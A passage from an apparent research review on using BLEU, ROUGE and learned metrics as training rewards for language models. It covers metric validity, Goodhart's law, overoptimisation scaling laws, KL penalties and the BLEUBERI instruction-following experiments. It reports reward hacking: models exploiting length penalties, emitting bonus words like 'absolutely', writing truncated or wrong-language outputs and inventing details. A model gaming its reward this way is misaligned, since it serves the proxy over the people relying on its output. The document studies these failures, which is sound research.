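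BLEU also gives no extra weight to words that determine a sentence's meaning. Replacing "not" with "never" preserves the warning about the drug, while replacing it with "very" turns the warning into a recommendation, yet both versions score 0.50. When a word is left out, the drop in score depends on the word's position. Without its opening "the", the reference sentence still scores 0.85 because every remaining n-gram matches.

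*RIVAL* (2025) argues that BLEU misses subtle differences in meaning even when it is assigned as a reward token by token. There are only isolated examples of errors in meaning from trained models, such as the headline "greece does not take radical measures" from Ranzato and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model. Without a count of such errors before and after training, nobody can tell whether the reward caused them.

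A model could also learn the habits of whoever wrote the references. If a translation agency always writes "utilise", a model trained on its work will get a higher reward for using that word too. If a translator regularly leaves out small details, the model will be rewarded for leaving them out. The experiments described so far did not test whether this happens.

There is better evidence that optimisation can exploit the way a metric treats length. Under BLEU, for example, the unfinished sentence "the drug is not" scores 0.47. Adding three irrelevant words to make "the drug is not on sale here" raises the score to 0.51, because removing the brevity penalty outweighs the loss of precision. Nakov and colleagues found that older translation systems tuned on smoothed BLEU produced translations that were too short, and Paulus and colleagues found that summarisers trained on ROUGE-2 produced summaries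 of the maximum length. Neither case involved a neural model trained on BLEU.

Finally, a model can lose variety. Expected BLEU is highest when the model always writes the best-scoring output, so the reward does nothing to preserve alternatives. Choshen and colleagues observed a fall in entropy during training, but a constant reward can also cause this, so BLEU isn't necessarily the cause.

### How well BLEU tracks human judgement

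Such cases would matter little if they were rare. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests metrics every year by comparing their scores with human ratings.

Freitag, Rei and colleagues ranked BLEU last of 13 reference-based metrics in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". BLEU's average rank over 201 comparisons was 5.31, against 1.20 for the best metric.

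The 2025 results were more favourable. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured agreement with human raters in two ways. The first was agreement on which of two translation systems is better overall, with more weight given to clear differences. The second was agreement on which of two translations of the same passage is better, with ties allowed.

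| Metric | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF, based on characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, a learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge, without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |

BLEU beat COMET-22 on both measures, which surprised Lavie and colleagues. They suggested several reasons, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, but did not settle on one.

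The last column is more relevant for training, because GRPO also compares outputs for the same prompt. The 54% agreement is only slightly below the best metric's 56%, and people find these comparisons hard too. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, ten professional annotators scored 651 Chinese–English translations. On average, each annotator's preferences matched the experts' final preferences on 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores.

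BLEU depends heavily on good references. WMT's raters ranked the human reference clearly above every machine translation in five language pairs, but much lower in three others. BLEU's system-level agreement with the raters was 0.151 lower in those three pairs than in the other five, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower.

BLEU can also fail to detect very bad translations. For example, some English–Serbian systems wrote in the wrong script, and raters gave many of their translations less than 10 points out of 100. Lavie and colleagues used F1 to measure how well each metric identified such translations. F1 combines the share of very bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were in fact very bad. A second human annotator scored 86% and BLEU scored 18%.

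*Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the 2026 results, for eight language directions. These include spBLEU but not ordinary BLEU. spBLEU counts pieces of words, so it resembles Token-ID BLEU. For comparing systems, spBLEU scored 0.885, COMET-22 scored 0.862, and the top official entry, a Gemini model used as a judge, scored 0.924. For individual passages, they scored 0.566, 0.610 and 0.736 respectively, on a different scale from the one used in 2025. BLEU-like scores are still respectable for ranking systems, but large language models have become much better at judging single passages.

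Small gains in BLEU are hard to interpret. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a BLEU difference of 0.87 points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but that the difference must reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly in the same direction. The BLEU gain in Google's human evaluation was 0.81 points, and most gains in the previous section's disputed experiments were smaller.

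### Why a correlation may not survive training

These figures describe translations that already existed. They don't guarantee that pushing BLEU up will push quality up, for several reasons.

A few unusual systems can create most of the correlation between BLEU and human ratings. Suppose four systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33 and human ratings of 71, 70, 70 and 71. The correlation is zero. Add a terrible system, with a BLEU of 10 and a rating of 30, and the correlation rises to 0.99. BLEU separates the terrible system from the others but is useless for choosing among the good ones, and a trained model usually starts among the good ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that such outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about a metric.

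When systems are not trained on BLEU, their scores differ mostly because their translation quality differs. Better data or a larger network improves the translations, and better translations share more words with the reference. Training on BLEU removes this link because it rewards any change that adds matches with the reference, whether or not the change improves the translation.

Some of the systems competing in 2025 had trained on a metric, usually a learned one. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have done so, COMET-22's agreement with human raters on system rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The organisers of the main translation competition gave a similar warning in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*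 (2025) about systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs.

BLEU did well in 2025 partly because few developers still optimise it. If it became a popular reward again, it could lose that advantage.

A metric's rank as a measure of quality is also a poor guide to how well it works as an optimisation target. Freitag and colleagues sampled 256 translations of each sentence from one model and chose the one that a metric scored as most similar to the rest. Human annotators then counted the errors in the chosen translations, weighting them by severity, so lower scores are better.

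| Metric used to choose | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| COMET-20 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |

The translations chosen with BLEU had fewer errors in two of the three directions, in the same year that BLEU ranked last as a metric. Choosing a typical translation is different from matching a single human reference, and the table does not include the model without this selection step. Still, this result is a good reason not to infer a reward's value from its correlation with human ratings.

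### Goodhart's law

People usually quote Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In his original 1975 version, which appears in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

The law covers several mechanisms, which differ in how much damage they do. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a widely used classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four variants:

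- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal only imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. For BLEU, luck includes happening to choose the same synonym as the translator.
- Extremal: the proxy and the goal go together in ordinary cases but separate in extreme ones. ROUGE may work well on normal summaries, but Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model learned to end summaries with broken sentences.
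- Causal: the proxy and the goal have a common cause, so changing the proxy directly doesn't affect the goal. Good translations tend to be about as long as the reference because they cover the same content. Filler adds the length without the content.
- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the proxy. A mild version is entering a translation competition with a system tuned on the metric that will score it.

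### When does more optimisation make things worse?

The regressional variant is the least harmful, as a simple model shows. Let V be the true quality of an output, X an error and U = V + X the proxy score. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an output with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = mean of V + (u − mean of U) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

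*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe regressional Goodhart. The fraction is between 0 and 1, so expected quality rises with the proxy score, but by a smaller amount. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the fraction is 1/5, and an output that scores five points above average is on average only one point better.

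In this example, the proxy scores the worse of two random outputs higher about 35% of the time. A training run could therefore include many cases like the drug sentences and still improve the model on average.

The result depends on the type of error. Suppose instead that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy measures it perfectly, except that a bug adds 10 points to the score of one output in a thousand. The table compares best-of-N selection under the two kinds of error.

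| Candidates | Normal error: proxy score | Normal error: true quality | Rare bug: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

Quality keeps rising with normal error, but with the bug it rises at first and then falls. A set of 1,000 candidates probably includes at least one that triggers the bug, and that candidate scores highest regardless of its quality.

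Mathematicians study this problem by looking at the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a metric's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, stricter selection on the metric eventually brings expected quality back to the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether further optimisation is useless, which is the weak form of the law, or harmful, which is the strong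 form.

BLEU can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This limit gives some protection, but the bug in the table also had a limit and still reversed the gains.

Even without extreme errors in the proxy, quality can start to fall while the proxy keeps rising if the relationship between the two changes during training. For example, if summaries get better with length up to 50 words and worse after that, a reward for length will first help and then hurt, even though length is measured exactly. For BLEU and ROUGE, this seems a more serious danger than extreme errors, because training can lead a model to write text unlike any in the studies that validated these metrics.

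### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised language models against these proxies, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

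The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The gold score, relative to the start, followed these formulas:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

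Here α determines the early gain and β the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β), and it loses the whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses the whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well for values up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so gold scores declined more slowly. More training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

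"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope to regressional Goodhart, and most of the gold score's decline to extremal Goodhart. Simple regressional error alone would not have made the gold score fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

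All these curves are for learned preference models, so they can't show how far someone can safely train on BLEU. A learned reward model can make strange mistakes on text unlike its training data, whereas BLEU applies the same counting rule to every text. But BLEU is less closely linked to quality to begin with, and more training data won't improve it. The closest thing to such a curve for a reference-based score is Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-N test, in which quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with their reward models.

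Work from 2025 and 2026 provides only suggestive evidence. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) combined a learned reward with BLEU and varied BLEU's weight. The quality score rose from 64.48 without BLEU to 67.25 at a weight of 0.05, then fell to 66.80 at 0.1. Too much weight on BLEU may therefore lower quality, although the fall is small and BLEU alone scored 65.49, still above the score without it. Mixed rewards can fail more severely, as in *MO-GRPO* (2025), where some models learned to answer in the wrong language. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation strictly, as a stage at which more proxy reward lowers true reward. Showing this for BLEU would require human ratings at several points in a training run, and no such study seems to exist.

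### The KL penalty

The usual way to limit overoptimisation is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing output y and p(y) is the trained model's, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / p₀(y))

and training maximises

(expected reward) − β × KL

The researcher chooses this β, which is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows quickly if the trained model often writes things that the starting model would almost never write.

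The penalty limits how much the model changes but can't correct a change in the wrong direction. Suppose the starting model writes each of the two drug sentences half the time. The best policy under the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), so the model writes the false sentence 96% of the time with β = 0.1 and 58% of the time with β = 1. Even a very strong penalty only brings the figure back towards 50%, and would hold back useful learning just as much.

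GRPO makes β harder to choose because it standardises the rewards in each group, so the penalty does much less to restrain updates based on trivial differences in BLEU.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores was larger. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

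Kwa and colleagues found that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very large expected reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, by writing something with an extreme score on rare occasions.

If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs. If training raises that rate to one in a hundred, the expected reward rises by at least 10 even if the other outputs don't improve, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. The starting model produces an error above a million once in a trillion outputs. Raising that rate to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the expected reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015.

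This can't happen with BLEU, because a BLEU score can't exceed 1. Suppose a model's outputs average 0.3, and it originally uses a trick that scores 1 in one output per million. To raise the average by 0.1, the model would have to use the trick in one output out of seven, which would put it at a KL divergence of about 1.6 from the original model. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and the two open reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails.

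The penalty is therefore reasonably good at stopping a model trained on BLEU from developing bizarre new behaviour. It is much less effective against mistakes that the starting model already makes often, such as dropping a "not", because the penalty grows only slightly when they become more common.

### Independent checks and more references

If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. Finding the peak requires a measure other than the reward. Google's team stopped when BLEU stopped rising on a development set. This guards against memorising the training data, but it can't detect a model that has learned to raise BLEU without translating better.

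The alternative measure should also make different mistakes from BLEU. ChrF would be a poor choice for a model trained on BLEU, because it compares the output with the same reference and rewards shared wording. Regular human ratings of a small sample would be better. A language model judge that reads the source text is cheaper. The judge in *Hy-MT3* matched the experts' preferences on 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved, and its repeated scores for the same translation varied much less than the scores of different people. But developers would need to keep such a judge out of the reward for it to remain independent.

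Adding references tackles the problem at its source, by making more good wordings count as matches. Suppose a second translator had written "this medicine is unsafe for children". The true sentence about the drug would then score 0.80 and the false one 0.59, so GRPO would push in the right direction. (The false sentence gains as well, because the new reference has six words and removes its brevity penalty.)

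But if the second translator had written "children should not take this medicine", the true sentence would score only 0.32, and the false one would still score higher, at 0.59. An extra reference helps when its wording happens to be close to the output's, but the number of acceptable wordings grows quickly with the length of the text.

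## Can BLEU teach a model to follow general instructions?

BLEU can teach a model to follow general instructions, at least if the model starts out poor at answering and has good references to learn from. The main evidence comes from Chang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), who trained language models on general requests with BLEU as the only reward, a method they call BLEUBERI. The results came close to those of training with a reward model. But ordinary supervised training on the same references did about as well, and in one case clearly better.

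The result is surprising because a request such as "suggest four headlines" has far more acceptable answers than a sentence has translations, and two good answers may share hardly any 4-grams. So before training any models, Chang and colleagues checked whether people tend to prefer whichever of two answers has the higher BLEU score.

### Agreement with people's choices

The researchers used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. After they removed ties and very short or long texts, 889 prompts were left. The data contains no reference answers, so they used answers from other models as references. They then counted how often users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

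| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The October 2025 version of the paper still gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the discrepancy matters little. BLEU's nine-point lead over the length rule is well outside that margin. In OpenAI's summarisation study, by contrast, ROUGE hardly did better than length.

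Much of this success depends on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from the tiny Qwen model did worse than the length rule. The method therefore needs a strong model to provide examples of good answers.

One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer that users preferred had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Like the reference, the preferred answer had a heading for each language and gave the population as 6.1 billion. BLEU gives "6.1" no special weight, but if the number had been wrong, no n-gram containing it would have matched the reference.

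Very long references worked badly. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement fell as this difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful ones.

The brevity penalty is probably another reason. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as the answer, making the answer 10% longer multiplies the penalty term by 1.5. If the reference is only 1.6 times as long, the same change multiplies it by 1.16. BLEU therefore behaves more like the rule of choosing the longer answer when it uses Gemini's references.

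The researchers also compared subject areas, using 18,219 prompts and references from Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Two correct solutions can contain the same equation written differently, and the software that splits text into words may handle equations badly.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. BERTScore compares words using a neural network's representation of their meaning. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

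### Training on the hardest prompts

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 English prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers. People wrote 45% of the answers, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers had a base model answer each prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO for 1,250 steps, one pass through those prompts, with eight outputs per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per output.

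They trained three base models, which had learned to continue text but which their developers had not yet trained as assistants. Llama-3.1-8B was too weak to start with GRPO, so they first gave it supervised training on all 50,000 examples. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with the smaller reward model and, separately, supervised training on the same 5,000 references.

GPT-4.1 mini graded the results on four sets of test prompts: MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

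| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, and training with the reward model raised it by 11.6. The difference came entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three tests, the two trained models scored within a point of each other. The gap was larger for the smaller Qwen model, which gained 3.7 points with BLEU and 6.1 with the reward model. The trained Llama models all scored within 1.6 points of each other, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated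 runs, so their order is weak evidence of which training method is better.

Training with a random reward did not meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. Qwen's large gains from random rewards in mathematics therefore did not extend to instruction following, and the model must have learned something from the BLEU scores.

The model may have learned something fairly basic from BLEU. Before BLEU training, the Qwen model responded to a request for four headlines about a discovery in bio-energy with a programming exercise about fruit baskets, with some Korean mixed in. After training, it wrote four headlines. When some outputs in a group answer the request and others ignore it, even a crude comparison with a reference can separate them. The unsafe drug example in the previous section was harder because both outputs answered the request, but only one was true.

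On WildBench's creative tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.3 to 66.7 after training on BLEU and to 67.2 after training on the reward model, even though scoring against a single reference could penalise originality. For the smaller model, the BLEU-trained version scored about three points lower than the version trained on the reward model.

### Is reinforcement learning needed?

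One pass of supervised training takes only about 156 steps, because it uses each reference once, while GRPO uses eight outputs per prompt. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues therefore extended supervised training to 1,250 steps. The longer supervised training beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and tied with BLEU on Llama.

Supervised training still needed less computation for the same number of steps. Both methods trained on about 40,000 texts, but GRPO had to generate its texts first, which is usually the slowest part of training. Chang and colleagues argue that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, and that BLEU remains largely competitive. The second claim is reasonable for two of the models, but not for the smaller Qwen model, where BLEU achieved only about half the gain of supervised training.

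The case for using BLEU is weak when good references are available. A reward model can improve a model without references, but BLEU needs them, and supervised training could use the same references directly. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation experiments, supervised training on the references worked much better than training with any BLEU reward.

Reinforcement learning also did not clearly help after supervised training. The Llama model had already trained on all 50,000 references, including the 5,000 used in the final stage. Training on BLEU then added 3.1 points, while one more supervised pass added 4.1.

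The style of the answers is a better argument for BLEU. The BLEU-trained version of the larger Qwen model averaged 686 tokens per answer, compared with 947 for the supervised version, and it repeated fewer phrases. However, the supervised version seems to be the one trained for a single pass, and longer supervised training might have fixed the rambling too.

### Which prompts and references work

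Chang and colleagues tested how the choice of prompts affected the larger Qwen model, using 1,000 prompts at a time. The hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, slightly higher than the main run's score with 5,000. Random prompts gave 40.7 and medium ones 38.8. The easiest gave 33.4, below the starting model's 34.3, although Chang and colleagues write in the appendix that BLEU improved the model in every setting.

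Hard prompts may work best because they include more cases where the base model fails to answer at all. On easy prompts, its outputs already resemble the reference, and GRPO turns the small remaining differences into full-sized updates. Results with the reward model depended less on this selection. Training on the prompts the reward model scored lowest, instead of those with the lowest BLEU, changed the Qwen results by less than a point, though the Llama model's score fell to 27.8.

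The next table shows the effect of the references, again with the 1,000 hardest prompts. The lengths are averages for the full set of 50,000.

| Source of the references | Average length in tokens | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3's own answers | – | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | – | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 41.9 |
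| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Training on Gemini's references achieved almost nothing, even though Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena. The 512-token limit probably contributed. Against a reference of 670 tokens, even a maximum-length output has a brevity penalty of about 0.73, and shorter outputs are penalised more. The reward would then favour writing until the limit cut the answer off, and BLEU would not penalise the missing conclusion.

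Agreement with people did not predict which reward would train the best model. Using five references gave higher agreement than using one, but training with them did not beat training with Tulu 3's single answers. Averaging BLEU with the reward model gave the highest agreement, yet the model trained on this average scored 43.9, lower than the one trained on BLEU alone. Models trained on other rewards scored 44.2 for BERTScore with five references and 41.6 for a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L.

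Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between a reference model's agreement with users and the score of a model trained on its answers. They call this moderately strong, but with only five reference models, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

They also tried making the model reason before answering, with BLEU applied only to the final answer. The score fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

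### Factual accuracy

Because BLEU is insensitive to meaning, training a model to maximise it might lead to false answers. Chang and colleagues tested this with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Google search results. Its main score combines the share of claims that the search results support (precision) with a measure of whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

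| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, current facts | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact, long factual answers | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, history | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest precision on all three sets. On FreshQA, 64% of its claims were supported, compared with 56% for the model trained with the reward model, whose answers were almost twice as long. This favours BLEU, though the leads on the other two sets are small.

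VeriScore checks whether the claims in an answer are supported, but not whether they answer the question. One question was about the age of the world's oldest verified living person. All three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different birthday. The BLEU-trained model never stated an age. It said that Tanaka had lived through both world wars, and VeriScore counted those claims as supported. VeriScore also accepted the claim that Tanaka lived through the Great Depression but rejected an almost identical one.

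### Human ratings

The human evaluation compared the larger Qwen model trained on BLEU with the version trained on the reward model. Two of the paper's co-authors judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Neither had set up the task or seen any outputs before.

The first annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so we would expect a score above 50% even if the two models were equally good.

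The other published numbers make it possible to compare wins with ties excluded. The reward model's version won 39 of the first annotator's judgments and 57 of the second's, a total of 96. Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 pairs, so each of the other 57 pairs had at least one tie. BLEU's version therefore won at most 87 of the 240 judgments.

A difference of 96 to 87 is too small to show that either model is better, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The evaluation supports the claim that the two models are roughly comparable, but it could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't include the supervised model, BLEU's closest competitor.

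### Did the models game BLEU?

Chang and colleagues conclude that the model trained to optimise BLEU gave more helpful and factual answers and did not overfit to superficial matches. Its outputs contain none of the broken fragments that training on ROUGE produced in summaries.

After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model oddly began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one began 52% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references began with the word, so it added very little to the BLEU score. Training on the reward model had a similar effect, with "Sure!" opening 35% and 71% of answers. The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training. They removed such openings before the human evaluation to keep the models anonymous, so the ratings don't show whether people found the openings annoying.

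An experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) suggests that 1,250 training steps would be long enough for a crude form of reward hacking to appear. The researchers trained a Llama model on scores from a reward model and added a bonus of half a standard deviation for any answer containing "absolutely". The share of answers containing the word rose from 3% after 40 steps to 95% after 100 steps. By then the model had written about 51,000 answers, compared with 40,000 in a BLEUBERI run.

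BLEU gives no such bonus for a single word, and subtler faults, such as copying the references' stock phrases, could take longer to develop. Chang and colleagues did not track output quality over a much longer run, so their results can't show whether quality would eventually fall while BLEU kept rising.

The 512-token limit also hides some possible problems. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model's answers to the test prompts averaged 922 tokens, but the training had never scored anything past the first 512. The limit would also have stopped a model from using very long outputs to raise its reward, although BLEU already discourages those because they lower precision.

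### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons were less favourable to BLEU. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compared the released BLEUBERI models with its own models, which were trained from the same starting points with a reward model. Across three sets of chat prompts and one of creative writing, the BLEUBERI models averaged 11.6 against 24.0 for Llama, and 19.7 against 30.2 for Qwen. BLEUBERI scored higher only on ArenaHard v2 with Qwen, by 12.8 to 10.8.

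That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the other models trained on different prompts, reasoned before answering and could write up to 4,096 tokens. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained the two Qwen base models with several rewards on the same 10,000 prompts, using reference answers from GPT-4o mini. The table shows average scores on five tests of instruction following.

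| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Checklist graded by a language model | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Supervised, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |

This confirms that a base model can learn a great deal from BLEU but not from a random reward. But training with BLEU improved the model only about three-quarters as much as training with the reward model. BLEU did worse than every other informative reward, and worse than supervised training. Part of the gap could be due to the prompts, which Jiang and colleagues chose at random. Chang and colleagues had found that random prompts did worse than hard ones. Jiang and colleagues were also comparing BLEU with a method they were proposing, so they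 had less reason to find the best settings for BLEU.

Their timings also weaken the argument that BLEU saves compute. Compared with a random reward, BLEU made each training step 0.7% longer and the reward model made it 8% longer. BLEU avoids the need to train a reward model, but researchers can download good ones for free, as both teams did.

### Other rewards based on references

Jiang and colleagues' own method, the "keywords and style" row of the table, is meant to reward the content of a reference without requiring its wording. A language model lists the key points an answer should cover, then picks short keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The model also writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the keyword score and the style score.

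The keyword score depends on the order and repetition of keywords. For each key point, the score is the length of the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts, divided by the larger of the two keyword counts. Suppose the keywords are "Yangtze", "2003" and "extinct". An answer that uses each once in that order scores 3/3, while an answer that goes through the list twice scores 3/6.

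When the researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. It had learned to write extremely long answers to include more keywords. BLEU's precision terms protect against this behaviour, though they have other faults.

The "probability of the reference" row uses RLPR, a method whose reward is the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer. It doesn't need a separate grader or require the output to match the reference's wording.

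Other researchers have kept word overlap but added checks. *EAPO* (2026), for example, trains models on open-ended questions using a reward that combines ROUGE-L, a format check, a neural measure of similarity to the reference, and a language model's rating of the reasoning.

BLEU may still be a good choice among the simple overlap scores. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on each score gave the best result on that score, usually at the expense of others, and training on BLEU gave the best average. But all these scores compare the output with the same reference, so the result is weak evidence of how people would rate the answers.

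Training on references can also make a model worse if it already writes better answers than they contain. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained as assistants. Some of the references were casual answers from Reddit. Training on ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's average rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5, and that of a smaller model from 3.21 to 2.62. Supervised training on the same references lowered both models' ratings by even more.

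Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts. They rated the larger ROUGE-trained model about the same as its starting point (3.31 against 3.21), although it repeated itself more and often gave generic definitions. They gave the model trained with the reward model only 2.55, although GPT-4 had rated it highest of the trained models. The reward model had scored longer answers so much higher that answers reached the 1,024-token limit within 60 training steps.

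## Are learned quality metrics safer rewards than BLEU?

Learned metrics are not safer than BLEU when a model trains on them alone. They can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference, which BLEU can't do. But models trained on them have learned to translate into the wrong language, invent details and write a fake reference. Combining a learned metric with other checks has worked better, and two of the studies below included BLEU in the combination.

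### How learned metrics work

A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings of earlier translations to predict how people would rate a new one. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference as input. COMETKiwi takes only the source and the translation, so it can score translations of text that has no reference translation. Researchers call this quality estimation.

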